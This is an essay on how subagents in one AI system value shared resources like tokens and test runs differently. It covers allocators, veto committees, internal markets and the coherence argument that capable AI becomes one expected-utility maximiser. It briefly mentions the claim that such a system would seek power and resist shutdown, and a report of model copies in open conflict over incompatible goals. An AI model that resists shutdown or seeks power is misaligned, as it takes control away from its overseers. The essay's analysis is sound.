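# Subagents, Committees and Internal Markets: Divergent Exchange Rates Inside One AI System

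## What it means for parts of one system to value resources differently

A composite system is one whose behaviour results from several parts, each a module, subagent or model that makes or influences choices by its own valuation. Many AI products now have this form. One language model plans a task and hands pieces of it to other models or copies of itself, which work separately and report back. The parts usually draw on the same limited resources, such as computing time, money or the number of tests they may run, and one part may value a resource far more than another does. This matters for forecasts about AI because, according to a well-known argument, a capable system cannot sustain such disagreements and will come to behave like a single agent with one set of values.

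Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting, for most uses, with an orchestrator, which plans and delegates, and subagents, which each carry out a bounded piece of work. In the guide's example, an orchestrator reviewing a code change sends one subagent to look for security holes, another to check that tests cover the new code, and others to judge its style and its fit with the rest of the program. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). According to *Create custom subagents*, a developer can also give each one a different model and a limit on the number of turns it takes.

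Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies a single agent frequently did better work than a set of specialists, often at lower cost, and that companies too often copy their organisation chart by giving each team its own subagent. This is one plausible reason subagents value resources differently, since a subagent written by the security team is likely to have that team's priorities.

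Developers have good reason to ration what the parts of a system consume. They usually measure consumption in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads or writes and that providers charge for. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that a multi-agent design typically uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that were stuck in a loop of mutual clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000, before anyone noticed. Budgets now come in several forms. The feature documented in Anthropic's *Task budgets* shows a model a running countdown of the tokens left for its whole task. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent that exhausts its budget pauses and returns control to the orchestrator. The scheme in *Agent Contracts* limits several resources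 at once, for instance 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software and five dollars. When a budget covers more than one resource, we can ask how much of one a part would give up for more of another.

### One swap

A part's exchange rate is how much of one resource it would give up for one more unit of another, at its present holdings. Suppose two subagents, A and B, each hold some tokens and the right to some test runs. A is looking for an intermittent fault and would give up as many as 40,000 tokens for one more run. B has runs to spare and would give one up for as few as 10,000. If they trade a run for 20,000 tokens, A gains the equivalent of 20,000 tokens, because it would have given up 40,000, and B gains 10,000. The combined gain of 30,000 is the gap between the two rates. A trade at any number of tokens between 10,000 and 40,000 benefits both parts, and the number only determines how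 they divide the gain. At 35,000 tokens, A would gain 5,000 and B 25,000.

If the swap does not happen, the parts bear an avoidable loss, meaning the gain they forgo when some reallocation would leave at least one better off and none worse off. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient when no such reallocation remains. The phrase "at its present holdings" matters too. After the swap A has one more run and fewer tokens, so it will probably pay less than 40,000 for the next one, and B will probably ask more than 10,000. Repeated swaps would then bring the two towards a common rate, at which all parts value the next unit alike. (That unequal rates imply a loss in general, and not only in an example with convenient numbers, needs a proof and some conditions.)

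A's rate of 40,000 tokens summarizes which swaps it would accept and which it would refuse. A subagent can have such a rate without having feelings about test runs or even storing a figure for them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes this point with a hospital administrator who would never let himself put a price on a life, but whose spending decisions fit one.

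### Who decides on the split

Under a central budget, one allocator decides what each part receives. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, built an allocator of this kind for a programming pipeline with four phases: planning, breaking the problem down, writing the code and refining it. A language model first estimates, for each phase *i*, how much a budget of *x* dollars would add to the quality of the result:

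*f*ᵢ(*x*) = *a*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*b*ᵢ*x*))

Here *a*ᵢ is the most that the phase can contribute, and *b*ᵢ governs how quickly it gets there. In the simplest version of the method, which adds the contributions together, the allocator searches for a single number λ such that *f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ in every phase that receives money, meaning that the last dollar adds the same amount in each. A phase whose first dollar would add less than λ receives nothing. Economists call λ the shadow price of the budget. With two resources, the allocator would need a shadow price for each, and the ratio of these prices would be the exchange rate in every phase that used both.

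Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested the method on 150 programming tasks, with a budget of half what the pipeline spent when it had no limit. A version that multiplies the phases' contributions, so that one failed phase lowers the overall result, kept 94.4% of the quality achieved without a limit. Letting a language model divide the budget kept 88.1%. The models were GPT-4o and its smaller variant, both from 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the rule for dividing the budget does not depend on the model.

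A limit on total spending prevents overspending but doesn't ensure that resources are divided well. Ye and Tan require that the budgets of delegated tasks never add up to more than the budget of the task above them, and in Docker's agent software delegated sessions draw on shared "wallets". A system in which A would give 40,000 tokens and B would accept 10,000 can satisfy either rule. Dividing resources well also requires information that a central allocator may lack. Anthropic warns that findings which pass through an orchestrator several times often lose critical details, and without information about A's intermittent fault, an allocator has no basis for giving A another test run.

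A committee, by contrast, is a set of parts that change the system's state only when none of them objects. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives the example of a committee choosing a pizza, where one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. They agree to trade a plain cheese pizza for one with both toppings. But one of them always objects to trading pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Systems in which a second model must accept a draft before it goes out already have something close to a veto. A committee would accept the swap at 20,000 tokens, provided that somebody proposed it as a package. A proposal that B give A a test run for nothing in return would fail if B cared only about its own work.

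In an internal market, the parts hold budgets and buy resources, or the right to act, from each other. No one has to know both rates, because A and B each compare the price only with its own rate. The weakness is that starting budgets limit bids, so a part with 5,000 tokens cannot bid 40,000 for a test run, however useful the run would be.

### The prediction about capable AI

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of one fixed numerical score over outcomes. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A coin toss that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so the agent should give up one apple for it. Such an agent has only one exchange rate between any two goods at given holdings, because both count towards the same score.

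Yudkowsky argues that a system wastes resources unless it values them consistently. In his example, a hospital administrator has a fixed budget and cares only about the number of lives saved. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 or a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could reverse both decisions, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. Apart from small indivisible remainders, he can avoid missing such improvements only by spending as though every life had the same price. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to gambles and concludes that an advanced machine intelligence that is not visibly defeating its own purposes will by default look, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximiser.

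The prediction at issue is that pressure against waste turns capable AI into a single expected-utility maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out the usual argument for it. The first premise is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not choose such a strategy. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. People who accept this conclusion often add that such a system would probably seek power and resist being shut down, which is why the argument has received so much attention. Thornley rejects the first premise because of a distinction that the word "waste" tends to obscure.

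### Being drained and missing out

A system is exploitable when it is liable to accept a series of trades that leaves it with strictly less than it started with. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with.

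Passing up a gain is a different failure from being drained. The system loses nothing, but it refuses trades that together would leave it with strictly more. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) retells a dispute in which Wentworth presses this point. A system that declines to give a mushroom for a pepper, and also declines to give a pepper for two mushrooms, has passed up a free mushroom. Soares concedes in the dialogue that he had sometimes used the phrase "you can't pump money out of it" in a way that blurred the two failures.

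The test-run example can produce either failure, depending on whose agreement each trade needs. Suppose A and B each trade with outsiders independently. An outsider buys a run from B for 11,000 tokens and sells it to A for 39,000. Each part gets a slightly better price than its own rate required, but the system has the same number of test runs as before and 28,000 fewer tokens. *Coherent Behavior in Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) describes a related possibility, in which an observer who deals with two or more players of a game at once can make a sure profit from the group rather than from any single player.

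Now suppose A and B share all their resources and each can veto any deal. An outsider offers to sell them a run for 15,000 tokens, and B vetoes the deal because it values a run at only 10,000. Another outsider offers to buy a run for 35,000, and A vetoes that deal because it values a run at 40,000. This system is safe from the trick that drained the other one. But the two deals together would have left it with the same number of runs and 20,000 more tokens, and a system with any single rate would have accepted at least one of them.

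The second system has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Similarly, the committee of A and B will not sell a run for 20,000 tokens or for 21,000, because its preferences have a gap from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens.

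This gap makes the prediction contestable. An expected-utility maximiser must rank any two options or be indifferent between them, so the committee is not one. Thornley argues that an agent with such gaps can still protect itself by following a simple policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If he is right, the threat of exploitation alone does not force a system to close its gaps, and the prediction depends on some further pressure against passing up gains.

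### One yardstick or several

How much a divergence in rates matters also depends on where it comes from. The parts may judge results by the same standard and differ only in how they value resources. In a programming pipeline whose only purpose is a correct program, A and B might have different rates because they know different things or because they started with the wrong allotments. The quality of the program then determines which of them should have the test run. Once B learns what A could do with the run, it has every reason to give it up without getting anything in return. The hospital administrator and the phases of Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's pipeline are in this position, which is why a central allocator can in principle handle all of the allocation.

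In other systems, the parts have different goals, which can happen even when they are built from the same model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of one model came into open conflict after receiving incompatible goals for a shared piece of software. In such a system, better information would not lead B to give up its test run, because A's success is worth nothing to B. B would want something in return. There is also no agreed measure for deciding whether a large benefit to A outweighs a small loss to B. That leaves the weaker standard of Pareto efficiency. Under this standard, a missed swap at 20,000 tokens is inefficient, but the standard doesn't determine whether A or B should have started with more resources.

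The prediction is therefore much easier to defend for a system that has a single score from the start, which its parts pursue badly. If the parts have different goals, some process would have to create that score. Christian List, a philosopher whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A* about swarms of AI agents, helped develop the view that collectives such as firms and states are best understood as goal-directed agents themselves. But a collective can pursue goals without maximising one fixed score.

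Different exchange rates within one system raise three questions. Must the system lose something by having them, and under what conditions? If so, does the loss disappear through trade among the parts, binding agreements between them, or outside selection by competition and training? Once the loss is gone, is the system a single expected-utility maximiser, or still a collection of parts that happen to share an exchange rate for the moment?

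## When unequal exchange rates imply an avoidable loss

The argument that a composite system loses something when its parts use different exchange rates starts with ordinary budgeting. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator has $100 million and many ways to save lives. His options include a liver transplant, at $1,000,000 per life saved, and a dialysis machine, at about $33,000 per life. He can also spend $10,000 on teaching nurses proper hygiene for inserting central lines (tubes into a large vein), which saves an expected 100 lives at $100 each.

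If he paid for the transplant and turned down the other two, reversing those decisions would save 102 more lives and $890,000. He can make a similar improvement whenever he has accepted an option that costs more per life than one he has rejected, as long as the options are small relative to the budget. If no such improvement remains, everything he accepted must cost less than some cut-off, perhaps $500,000 per life, and everything he rejected must cost more. If nothing on the list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, any cut-off in that range describes his choices equally well.

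Now suppose each department head decides how to spend a separate budget. The head of transplant surgery has money to spare and pays $1,000,000 to save a life, while the head of nursing has run out and cannot pay $100 to save one. Each may be spending their own budget as well as possible, yet cancelling the transplant to pay for the training would save 99 more lives. The loss comes from how the money is divided between departments, so neither head could find it by checking their own department's accounts.

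### Three parts and one basket of fruit

The trader who goes from eight apples and one orange to five apples and one orange could also be a system whose three parts share a basket and make one trade each. The first part gives eight apples for two oranges, so it values an orange at four apples or more. The second sells an orange for two apples, so it values one at two apples or less. The third sells an orange for three apples. No part makes a mistake by its own valuation, but the system buys two oranges for eight apples and sells two for five, losing three apples. No single exchange rate could explain all three trades, because it would have to be both at least four apples per orange and at most two.

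Nau and McCardle (1991) prove a general version in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*. For any list of trades that someone will accept in small amounts, either an opponent can combine them into a sure profit, or there is one set of prices at which every trade on the list is worth at least zero to the person accepting it. The theorem covers bets, which pay different sums in different states of the world, but the algebra is the same when kinds of fruit replace states.

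The proof assumes that accepting one trade doesn't affect willingness to accept another, which is reasonable only when trades are small. It allows inexact rates, so an agent may buy at one price and insist on a higher one when selling. An avoidable loss arises when one part's buying price is above another part's selling price.

### Equal gains from the next unit

The general result is easiest to state for a resource that the parts can divide as finely as they like. Suppose several parts share *B* units of compute, part *i* produces *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) from *x*ᵢ units, and the system's output is the sum. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Write *f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) for the marginal gain, the extra output per unit from a very small addition. Then total output is highest exactly when the parts use all the compute and some number λ satisfies two conditions:

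*f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ for every part that holds some of the resource

*f*ᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every part that holds none

To see why the conditions are necessary, suppose one part has a marginal gain of 3 and another, which holds some compute, has a marginal gain of 2. Moving a small amount *d* from the second to the first adds about 3*d* and loses about 2*d*, so the original division was not the best. The conditions are also sufficient when returns diminish. A part that receives *d* extra units then gains at most λ*d*, and a part that gives up *d* units loses at least λ*d*, so no reallocation can increase the total.

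With two resources, the conditions apply to each, and a part's exchange rate is the ratio of its two marginal gains. If one more test run adds 8 points of quality and another thousand tokens add 0.2, a run is worth 40,000 tokens to that part. Two parts with different rates cannot have equal marginal gains in both resources, so a system meant to maximize total output is losing some of it. Equal rates rule out gains from swaps, but a system with a single purpose may still gain by transferring resources from one part to another with nothing given in return. For example, a second part that gets 4 points from a run and 0.1 from a thousand tokens also has a rate of 40,000, but each run and each token would add twice as much quality in the first part.

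In a small example, two parts share 100 units of compute. The first produces 10√*a* from *a* units and the second 20√*b* from *b* units, so their marginal gains are 5/√*a* and 10/√*b*. The best split makes these gains equal, which requires *b* to be four times *a*. The first part therefore gets 20 units and the second gets 80, which produces 223.6 in total, and λ is about 1.12.

This λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the problem, is the same shadow price as in the programming pipeline, and it works as an internal price. The system charges each part λ units of output per unit of compute, and each part chooses the amount that maximises its output minus that charge. At a price of 1, the parts choose 25 and 100 units, more than the 100 the system has. At 1.25 they choose 16 and 64, which leaves 20 units idle. At about 1.12 their choices add up to exactly 100. Each part's choice depends only on the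 price and its own returns. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this property to divide compute among the questions put to a language model, because once the price is fixed, the best budget for each question no longer depends on the others.

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that part of this reasoning does not require diminishing returns. When the parts make their best choices at a given price for compute, no other division of the total they use produces more. Another division that used no more compute would cost no more at that price. If it produced more, it would also leave a larger surplus, so the parts would not have made their best choices. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*,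 point out that for many practical problems, no price makes the parts request exactly the amount available. Diminishing returns, together with some mild technical conditions, guarantee that such a price exists.

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) calls the equal-gain condition the "Resource Balance Principle" and illustrates it with the human body. If a slightly larger heart would do more good than the same volume of lung, the body should have a larger heart and smaller lungs. He predicts that a self-improving system would rebalance its parts in this way as one of its first steps. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) applies the principle to computation, memory and the effort spent on proving theorems. In both works the parts serve a single utility function from the start, so the principle cannot explain how parts with different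 goals would come to share one.

### How much a gap costs

Departures from the best split in the square-root example have very unequal costs:

| Split of the 100 units | Marginal gains | Ratio | Total output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 1.12 and 1.12 | 1 | 223.6 | none |
| 23.2 / 76.8 | 1.04 and 1.14 | 1.1 | 223.4 | 0.08% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.71 and 1.41 | 2 | 212.1 | 5% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.56 and 2.24 | 4 | 178.9 | 20% |

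The equal split is as bad as throwing away 10 units of compute and dividing the other 90 perfectly. A 10% gap is as bad as throwing away about 0.15 units.

For small gaps, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. The first unit that moves to the better use gains the whole difference in marginal gains, and the last gains almost nothing, so the average is about half the difference. The number of units that need to move is itself roughly proportional to the gap. Halving the gap therefore halves both factors and cuts the loss to about a quarter. (Whether selection would act on a loss of 0.08% is a separate question.)

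This result depends on diminishing returns. A small difference in rates is good evidence of a small loss only if the rates would change quickly as units were reallocated. If the two parts produced *a* and 1.1*b*, returns would not diminish, and the gap would be 10% at every split. Giving all 100 units to the first part would then produce 100 instead of 110, a loss of 9%.

The experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen are consistent with this. On their programming tasks, the best division was uneven, with about half the budget going to the refinement phase. An equal split lowered the score by 5 to 6 points, roughly a tenth of the total. On a question-answering pipeline whose three phases warranted similar amounts, an equal split did as well as their method. Adding random errors of 50% to the estimated returns in the programming pipeline lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Correlated errors of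 the same size did more damage and erased the method's advantage over letting a language model divide the budget.

### Parts that want different things

Now suppose that the two parts in the square-root example have different goals, and nobody has a reason to add their outputs. The 20% loss at 80/20 disappears, because moving compute to the second part reduces the first part's output. Every division of the 100 units is Pareto-efficient, even 99 to 1, because with only one resource the parts have nothing to swap.

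A loss can reappear once there are two resources. When A and B fail to swap tokens for a test run, the system misses a Pareto improvement, a change that helps at least one part and harms none. We can measure the loss without deciding whose goal matters more, by counting the tokens we could remove while leaving both parts no worse off. If we take 40,000 tokens from A, give 10,000 of them to B, and give B's test run to A, the remaining 30,000 tokens are the avoidable loss. This figure is in tokens, and it would be different if we counted in test runs.

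A trade may do nothing for the system even if both parts expect to gain from it. According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a Pareto improvement is less compelling when it rests on different beliefs. Suppose A estimates a 90% chance that a patch works, B estimates a 10% chance, and they bet 1,000 tokens at even odds. Each expects to win 800 tokens on average, but the system has the same number of tokens whoever wins. If the parts serve one purpose, comparing their evidence would be more useful than betting.

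### Where unequal rates cost nothing

Large, all-or-nothing options can make the best possible set of choices look inconsistent. Yudkowsky concedes that the administrator may have to refuse a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, because he has only half the money. The problem can also arise when he can afford any one of the options. Say he has $10 million left and three options: $6 million to save 18 lives, $5 million to save 14, and $5 million to save 13. The first is the cheapest per life, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, which together save 27 lives. No price per life reproduces the choice of those two, because any price high enough to justify them also justifies the first. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* gives the exact condition for all-or-nothing choices, which is that prices can find the best selection only if it lies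 at a corner of the region the constraints would allow if options could be bought in fractions. Brooks and Geoffrion note that a price can still come close when there are many small options.

When returns are increasing, the division that equalizes marginal gains may be the worst one. If two parts each produce output equal to the square of the compute they receive, a 50/50 split of 100 units gives them equal marginal gains and a total output of 5,000. Giving all 100 units to one part produces 10,000.

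Language models can show a milder form of this. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model working on a mathematics problem gains almost nothing from extra tokens until it has enough to reach a solution, after which accuracy climbs quickly and levels off. If every problem gets too few tokens, the marginal gains are all equal, near zero. The paper's method therefore compares the total benefit of attempting a problem with the total tokens it would use, valued at the same rate per token for every problem, and abandons problems where the benefit is smaller. On a balanced mix of problems with an average of 256 tokens each, the method raised accuracy from 3.0% under an equal split to 14.6%. With an average of 2,048 tokens each, accuracy rose only from 21.6% to 22.8%.

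A part that holds none of a resource may also keep a different rate forever. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes two people who each have an apple and a banana. One always values an apple at two bananas, and the other values a banana at two apples. They trade until one has both apples and the other both bananas. Their rates still differ fourfold, but no further trade would benefit both. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) deals with dividing a fixed number of attempts among problems. If each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of success, adding one to the *k* already allotted adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ expected solutions, because the extra attempt matters only if the other *k* all fail. A sixth attempt at a problem with even odds adds about 0.016 expected solutions, while a first attempt at a problem with a 1% chance adds 0.01, so the harder problem should get none when attempts are scarce.

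Arranging an exchange also uses resources. If A and B would need 35,000 tokens of discussion to arrange a swap worth 30,000, they should leave things as they are. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for such overhead by adding a charge to the price of a token for delay or for calling an outside tool. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that estimating the returns took resources equal to about a third of the tight budget they were dividing. When they deducted the estimate from that budget, their advantage on the question-answering pipeline was no longer statistically significant. A sensible system will leave small gaps open, because the benefit of closing a gap falls with the square of its size, while the effort of finding it may not fall at all.

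Some gaps between exchange rates exist only because two different goods share a name. Suppose A runs on a model that costs $1 per million tokens and B on one that costs $4. A's 40,000 tokens and B's 10,000 both cost four cents, so the parts have the same rate in dollars. Time and place can also make goods different, since a test run before a deadline is not interchangeable with one after it.

Earmarks can look wasteful for a similar reason. Omohundro expects capable systems to keep copies of their data in different places, even though a spare copy usually adds nothing. If a reserved test run has a 1% chance of being worth 2,000,000 tokens and is otherwise useless, its expected value is 20,000 tokens, so selling it for 10,000 would be a mistake.

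Other earmarks discourage exaggeration. An allocator that gives more to whichever part reports the greatest need rewards parts for overstating their needs. Fixed budgets remove that incentive but cause some misallocation. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, argue that this problem should matter less in software, because designers choose what each part is rewarded for, so they don't need auctions or other devices to elicit honesty. The argument is convincing for the simple learning programs they had in mind, but weaker for parts built from language models, whose behaviour also depends on training that the designer of the larger system may not control.

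### When an outsider gets the difference

In the equal split of the square-root example, the system produces 212.1 units of output when it could have produced 223.6, and nobody receives the difference because it is never produced. Suppose instead that each part owns its compute and output and can trade with a broker. The broker buys a unit of compute from the first part for 0.8 units of output and sells it to the second for 1.3, keeping 0.5. Both parts benefit, because the unit was worth about 0.7 to the first and 1.4 to the second. Each further trade yields less, and no profitable trade remains once the two parts' marginal gains are equal. As long as the parts accept only trades that benefit them, the broker can take no more than the output the system was already losing.

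A shared stock with fixed rates, such as the fruit basket, has no such protection. If the parts' rates stay the same as apples are lost, outsiders can repeat the trades on a smaller scale until hardly any apples remain.

Nau and McCardle remark that welfare economists call the absence of such sure profits Pareto optimality. The two conditions coincide when each part can accept trades independently, but not when there is a veto. For example, no outsider could take a sure profit from the committee of A and B, yet the committee passed up 20,000 tokens.

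## Trade gives the parts a common rate, but that rate can move

Parts that own their resources and can trade them do not need a central allocator to reach a common rate. Soares's dialogue with Wentworth describes a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each care only about their own peppers (*p*) and mushrooms (*m*):

Alice's utility = log₁₀(*p*) + 0.5 log₁₀(*m*)

Bob's utility = 0.5 log₁₀(*p*) + log₁₀(*m*)

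Alice's exchange rate, the ratio of her marginal gains, is *p*/(2*m*) peppers per mushroom, and Bob's is 2*p*/*m*. If both start with 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms, Alice would give half a pepper for a mushroom and Bob would give two. Suppose Bob buys mushrooms from Alice for one pepper each. After ten purchases, Alice has 60 peppers and 40 mushrooms, so her rate has risen to 0.75, while Bob's has fallen to 1.33. If they can trade fractions, both rates reach 1 after about 16.7 purchases, and no further trade would benefit both.

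Trade makes Alice's and Bob's rates equal, but the common rate depends on the price they agree on, because that price affects who ends up richer. The final rate would be about 0.96 peppers per mushroom if Alice captured the whole gain from trade, and about 1.04 if Bob did. Larger differences in wealth can move it much further.

### The rate depends on who is rich

Whatever the price, Alice keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and one third in mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. Suppose the market contains 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and Alice owns a share *s* of the total wealth. Demand for mushrooms equals supply when a mushroom costs (2 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) peppers.

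| Alice's share of the wealth | Peppers per mushroom |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| 25% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| all | 0.5 |

The stock of goods and both traders' tastes are the same in every row, but the price of a mushroom varies by a factor of four.

Two markets can also have the same price and respond differently to the same offer. At 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice holds 6 peppers for each of her mushrooms and Bob holds 1.5. (The published dialogue swaps these holdings.) Suppose an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, twice the market price. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the deal multiplies her peppers by 1.5 and halves her mushrooms. This changes her utility by log₁₀(1.5) − 0.5 log₁₀(2), or about +0.026, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the deal triples his peppers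 and halves his mushrooms. This changes his utility by 0.5 log₁₀(3) − log₁₀(2), or about −0.062, so he refuses. The lowest price for the 10,000 mushrooms is about 49,700 peppers for Alice and 90,000 for Bob.

Someone with a full inventory could tell these two markets apart, because one has four times as many peppers. But trading can also produce a difference that an inventory of the totals would not reveal. At the earlier point where the common rate is 1, Alice has 66.7 peppers and 33.3 mushrooms, and Bob has the reverse. If an outsider then offers 20 peppers for ten mushrooms, either trader would gladly sell, and the market would end up with 120 peppers and 90 mushrooms whoever made the sale. But once the two trade with each other at a single price, their common rate settles at 1.35 if Alice made the sale and 1.41 if Bob did. When the next outsider quotes 1.38 peppers per mushroom, the market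 will therefore sell mushrooms if Alice made the earlier sale and buy them if Bob did.

### Path dependence and committees

A system has path-dependent preferences when its choices depend on how it reached its present state. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth attributes such preferences to hidden state, or internal variables that change with the system's own choices. In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth.

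His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if we treat New York as two states, one for each route. The traveller can never exchange one for the other, so the preferences do not need to rank them. Similarly, a market never chooses between two distributions of its own wealth, because its members won't spontaneously give each other wealth.

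Wentworth's more general claim is that any preferences without cycles are equivalent to those of a committee whose members must all agree to a change. To see how this works, draw an arrow from one option to another whenever the system would make that move. If the arrows never lead in a circle, we can give every option a list of scores, one for each committee member, so that the system moves from X to Y only when Y scores at least as high on the whole list and higher somewhere. In the pizza example, the scores for pepperoni and mushrooms are:

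- plain cheese: (0, 0)
- pepperoni: (1, 0)
- mushroom: (0, 1)
- both toppings: (1, 1)

Pepperoni has the higher first score and mushroom has the higher second score, so the committee keeps whichever it has. The smallest number of scores that can reproduce a set of preferences is called its *order dimension*, which is two here. If the order dimension were one, a single score would rank all the options. The system would then trade the lower-scoring pizza for the higher-scoring one or, if the scores were equal, switch for a small bonus. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

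The construction describes a system's behaviour but reveals very little about how the system works inside. A single program that looked up its answers in a table could have preferences of order dimension two. The scores also leave some choices open. A committee with a plain pizza would accept either pepperoni or mushroom, so something outside its preferences, such as which offer comes first, determines which one it gets and then keeps.

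### When one imaginary agent can stand in for many

Economists have studied a closely related problem for much longer. Many of their models assume that a country's households behave like a representative agent, a single imaginary maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole group. Jackson and Yariv (2018) summarise the main results in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*.

Gorman found in 1953 that, under one restrictive condition, a group's total purchases depend only on prices and total income, not on how the members divide that income. The condition is that, at given prices, each member's purchases rise with income along a straight line and all the lines have the same slope. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because Alice spends a third of any extra wealth on mushrooms and Bob spends two thirds. Moving wealth from her to him therefore raises the total demand for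 mushrooms. If both had Alice's utility function, the distribution of wealth would not affect the rate.

Preferences can also satisfy the condition if all extra income goes to one good. Suppose every subagent has plenty of tokens and values each additional one equally. Giving a subagent more tokens would not change how many test runs it wanted at a given price, so redistributing tokens would not change the price of a run. This may be a reasonable approximation when budgets are generous, but it fails when a subagent has too few tokens to bid for what it needs.

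When Gorman's condition fails, a group can behave very differently from its members. If a person with consistent preferences buys basket A when they could afford basket B, they will not buy B when they can still afford A. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand can violate this requirement, and others like it, even if every individual satisfies them all.

Jackson and Yariv's own result concerns an agent of the same general type as the group's members, whose utility from the group's average holdings always equals the average of the members' utilities. Such an agent exists only if every member's utility is a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of each good, with the same fixed amounts for everyone. Members like that have identical exchange rates before any trading begins, so a group whose members disagree about rates can't have a representative of this kind.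 Neither can a group with logarithmic utilities like those of Alice and Bob.

This is a demanding definition, and the theorem does not show that no utility function of any kind could describe a market. In fact, Alice and Bob behave like one agent for as long as their shares of the wealth stay fixed. If Alice's share is *s*, the market divides the goods exactly as a planner would who maximised

*s* × Alice's utility + (1 − *s*) × Bob's utility

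Each trader's share of the wealth acts as a weight. If a planner weighted the traders equally and could redistribute goods after the outsider bought ten mushrooms, the rate would be 1.33 no matter who sold them. The market has no such planner, so its weights change as it trades.

### When the parts make different forecasts

A theorem by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, is a well-known justification for fixed weights. If each member of a group maximises expected utility, the group as a whole does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the same weights apply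 in every situation, but that the theorem assumes all members use the same probabilities.

*Why Subagents?* sets uncertainty aside and leaves open how to extend its argument to gambles. The extension is hard partly because subagents can disagree about probabilities. Suppose Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4, and they start with equal weights in deciding how a shared system should act tomorrow. Alice would gladly give up some influence in dry weather, which she thinks unlikely, for more influence if it rains, and Bob would gladly accept. By their own forecasts, both would therefore do better with this trade than with an agreement that kept their weights equal in all weather.

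*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that, after each observation, an efficient agreement must multiply the weight on each party's utility by the probability that party gave to the observation. Rain changes the weights from 1:1 to 0.8:0.4, or 2:1, while a dry day changes them to 0.2:0.6, or 1:3. If Alice and Bob divide 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms after they learn the weather, their common rate will be 0.8 peppers per mushroom after rain and 1.4 after a dry day, compared with 1 under equal weights.

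Both parties expect to gain from this arrangement. Suppose they have 100 units of compute to divide tomorrow, and each values compute logarithmically. Under the efficient agreement, Alice gets 66.7 units after rain and 25 after a dry day. Given her forecast, she values this as much as 54.8 units for certain. Given his forecast, Bob values the remainder as much as 54.2 units for certain. An equal split would give each 50.

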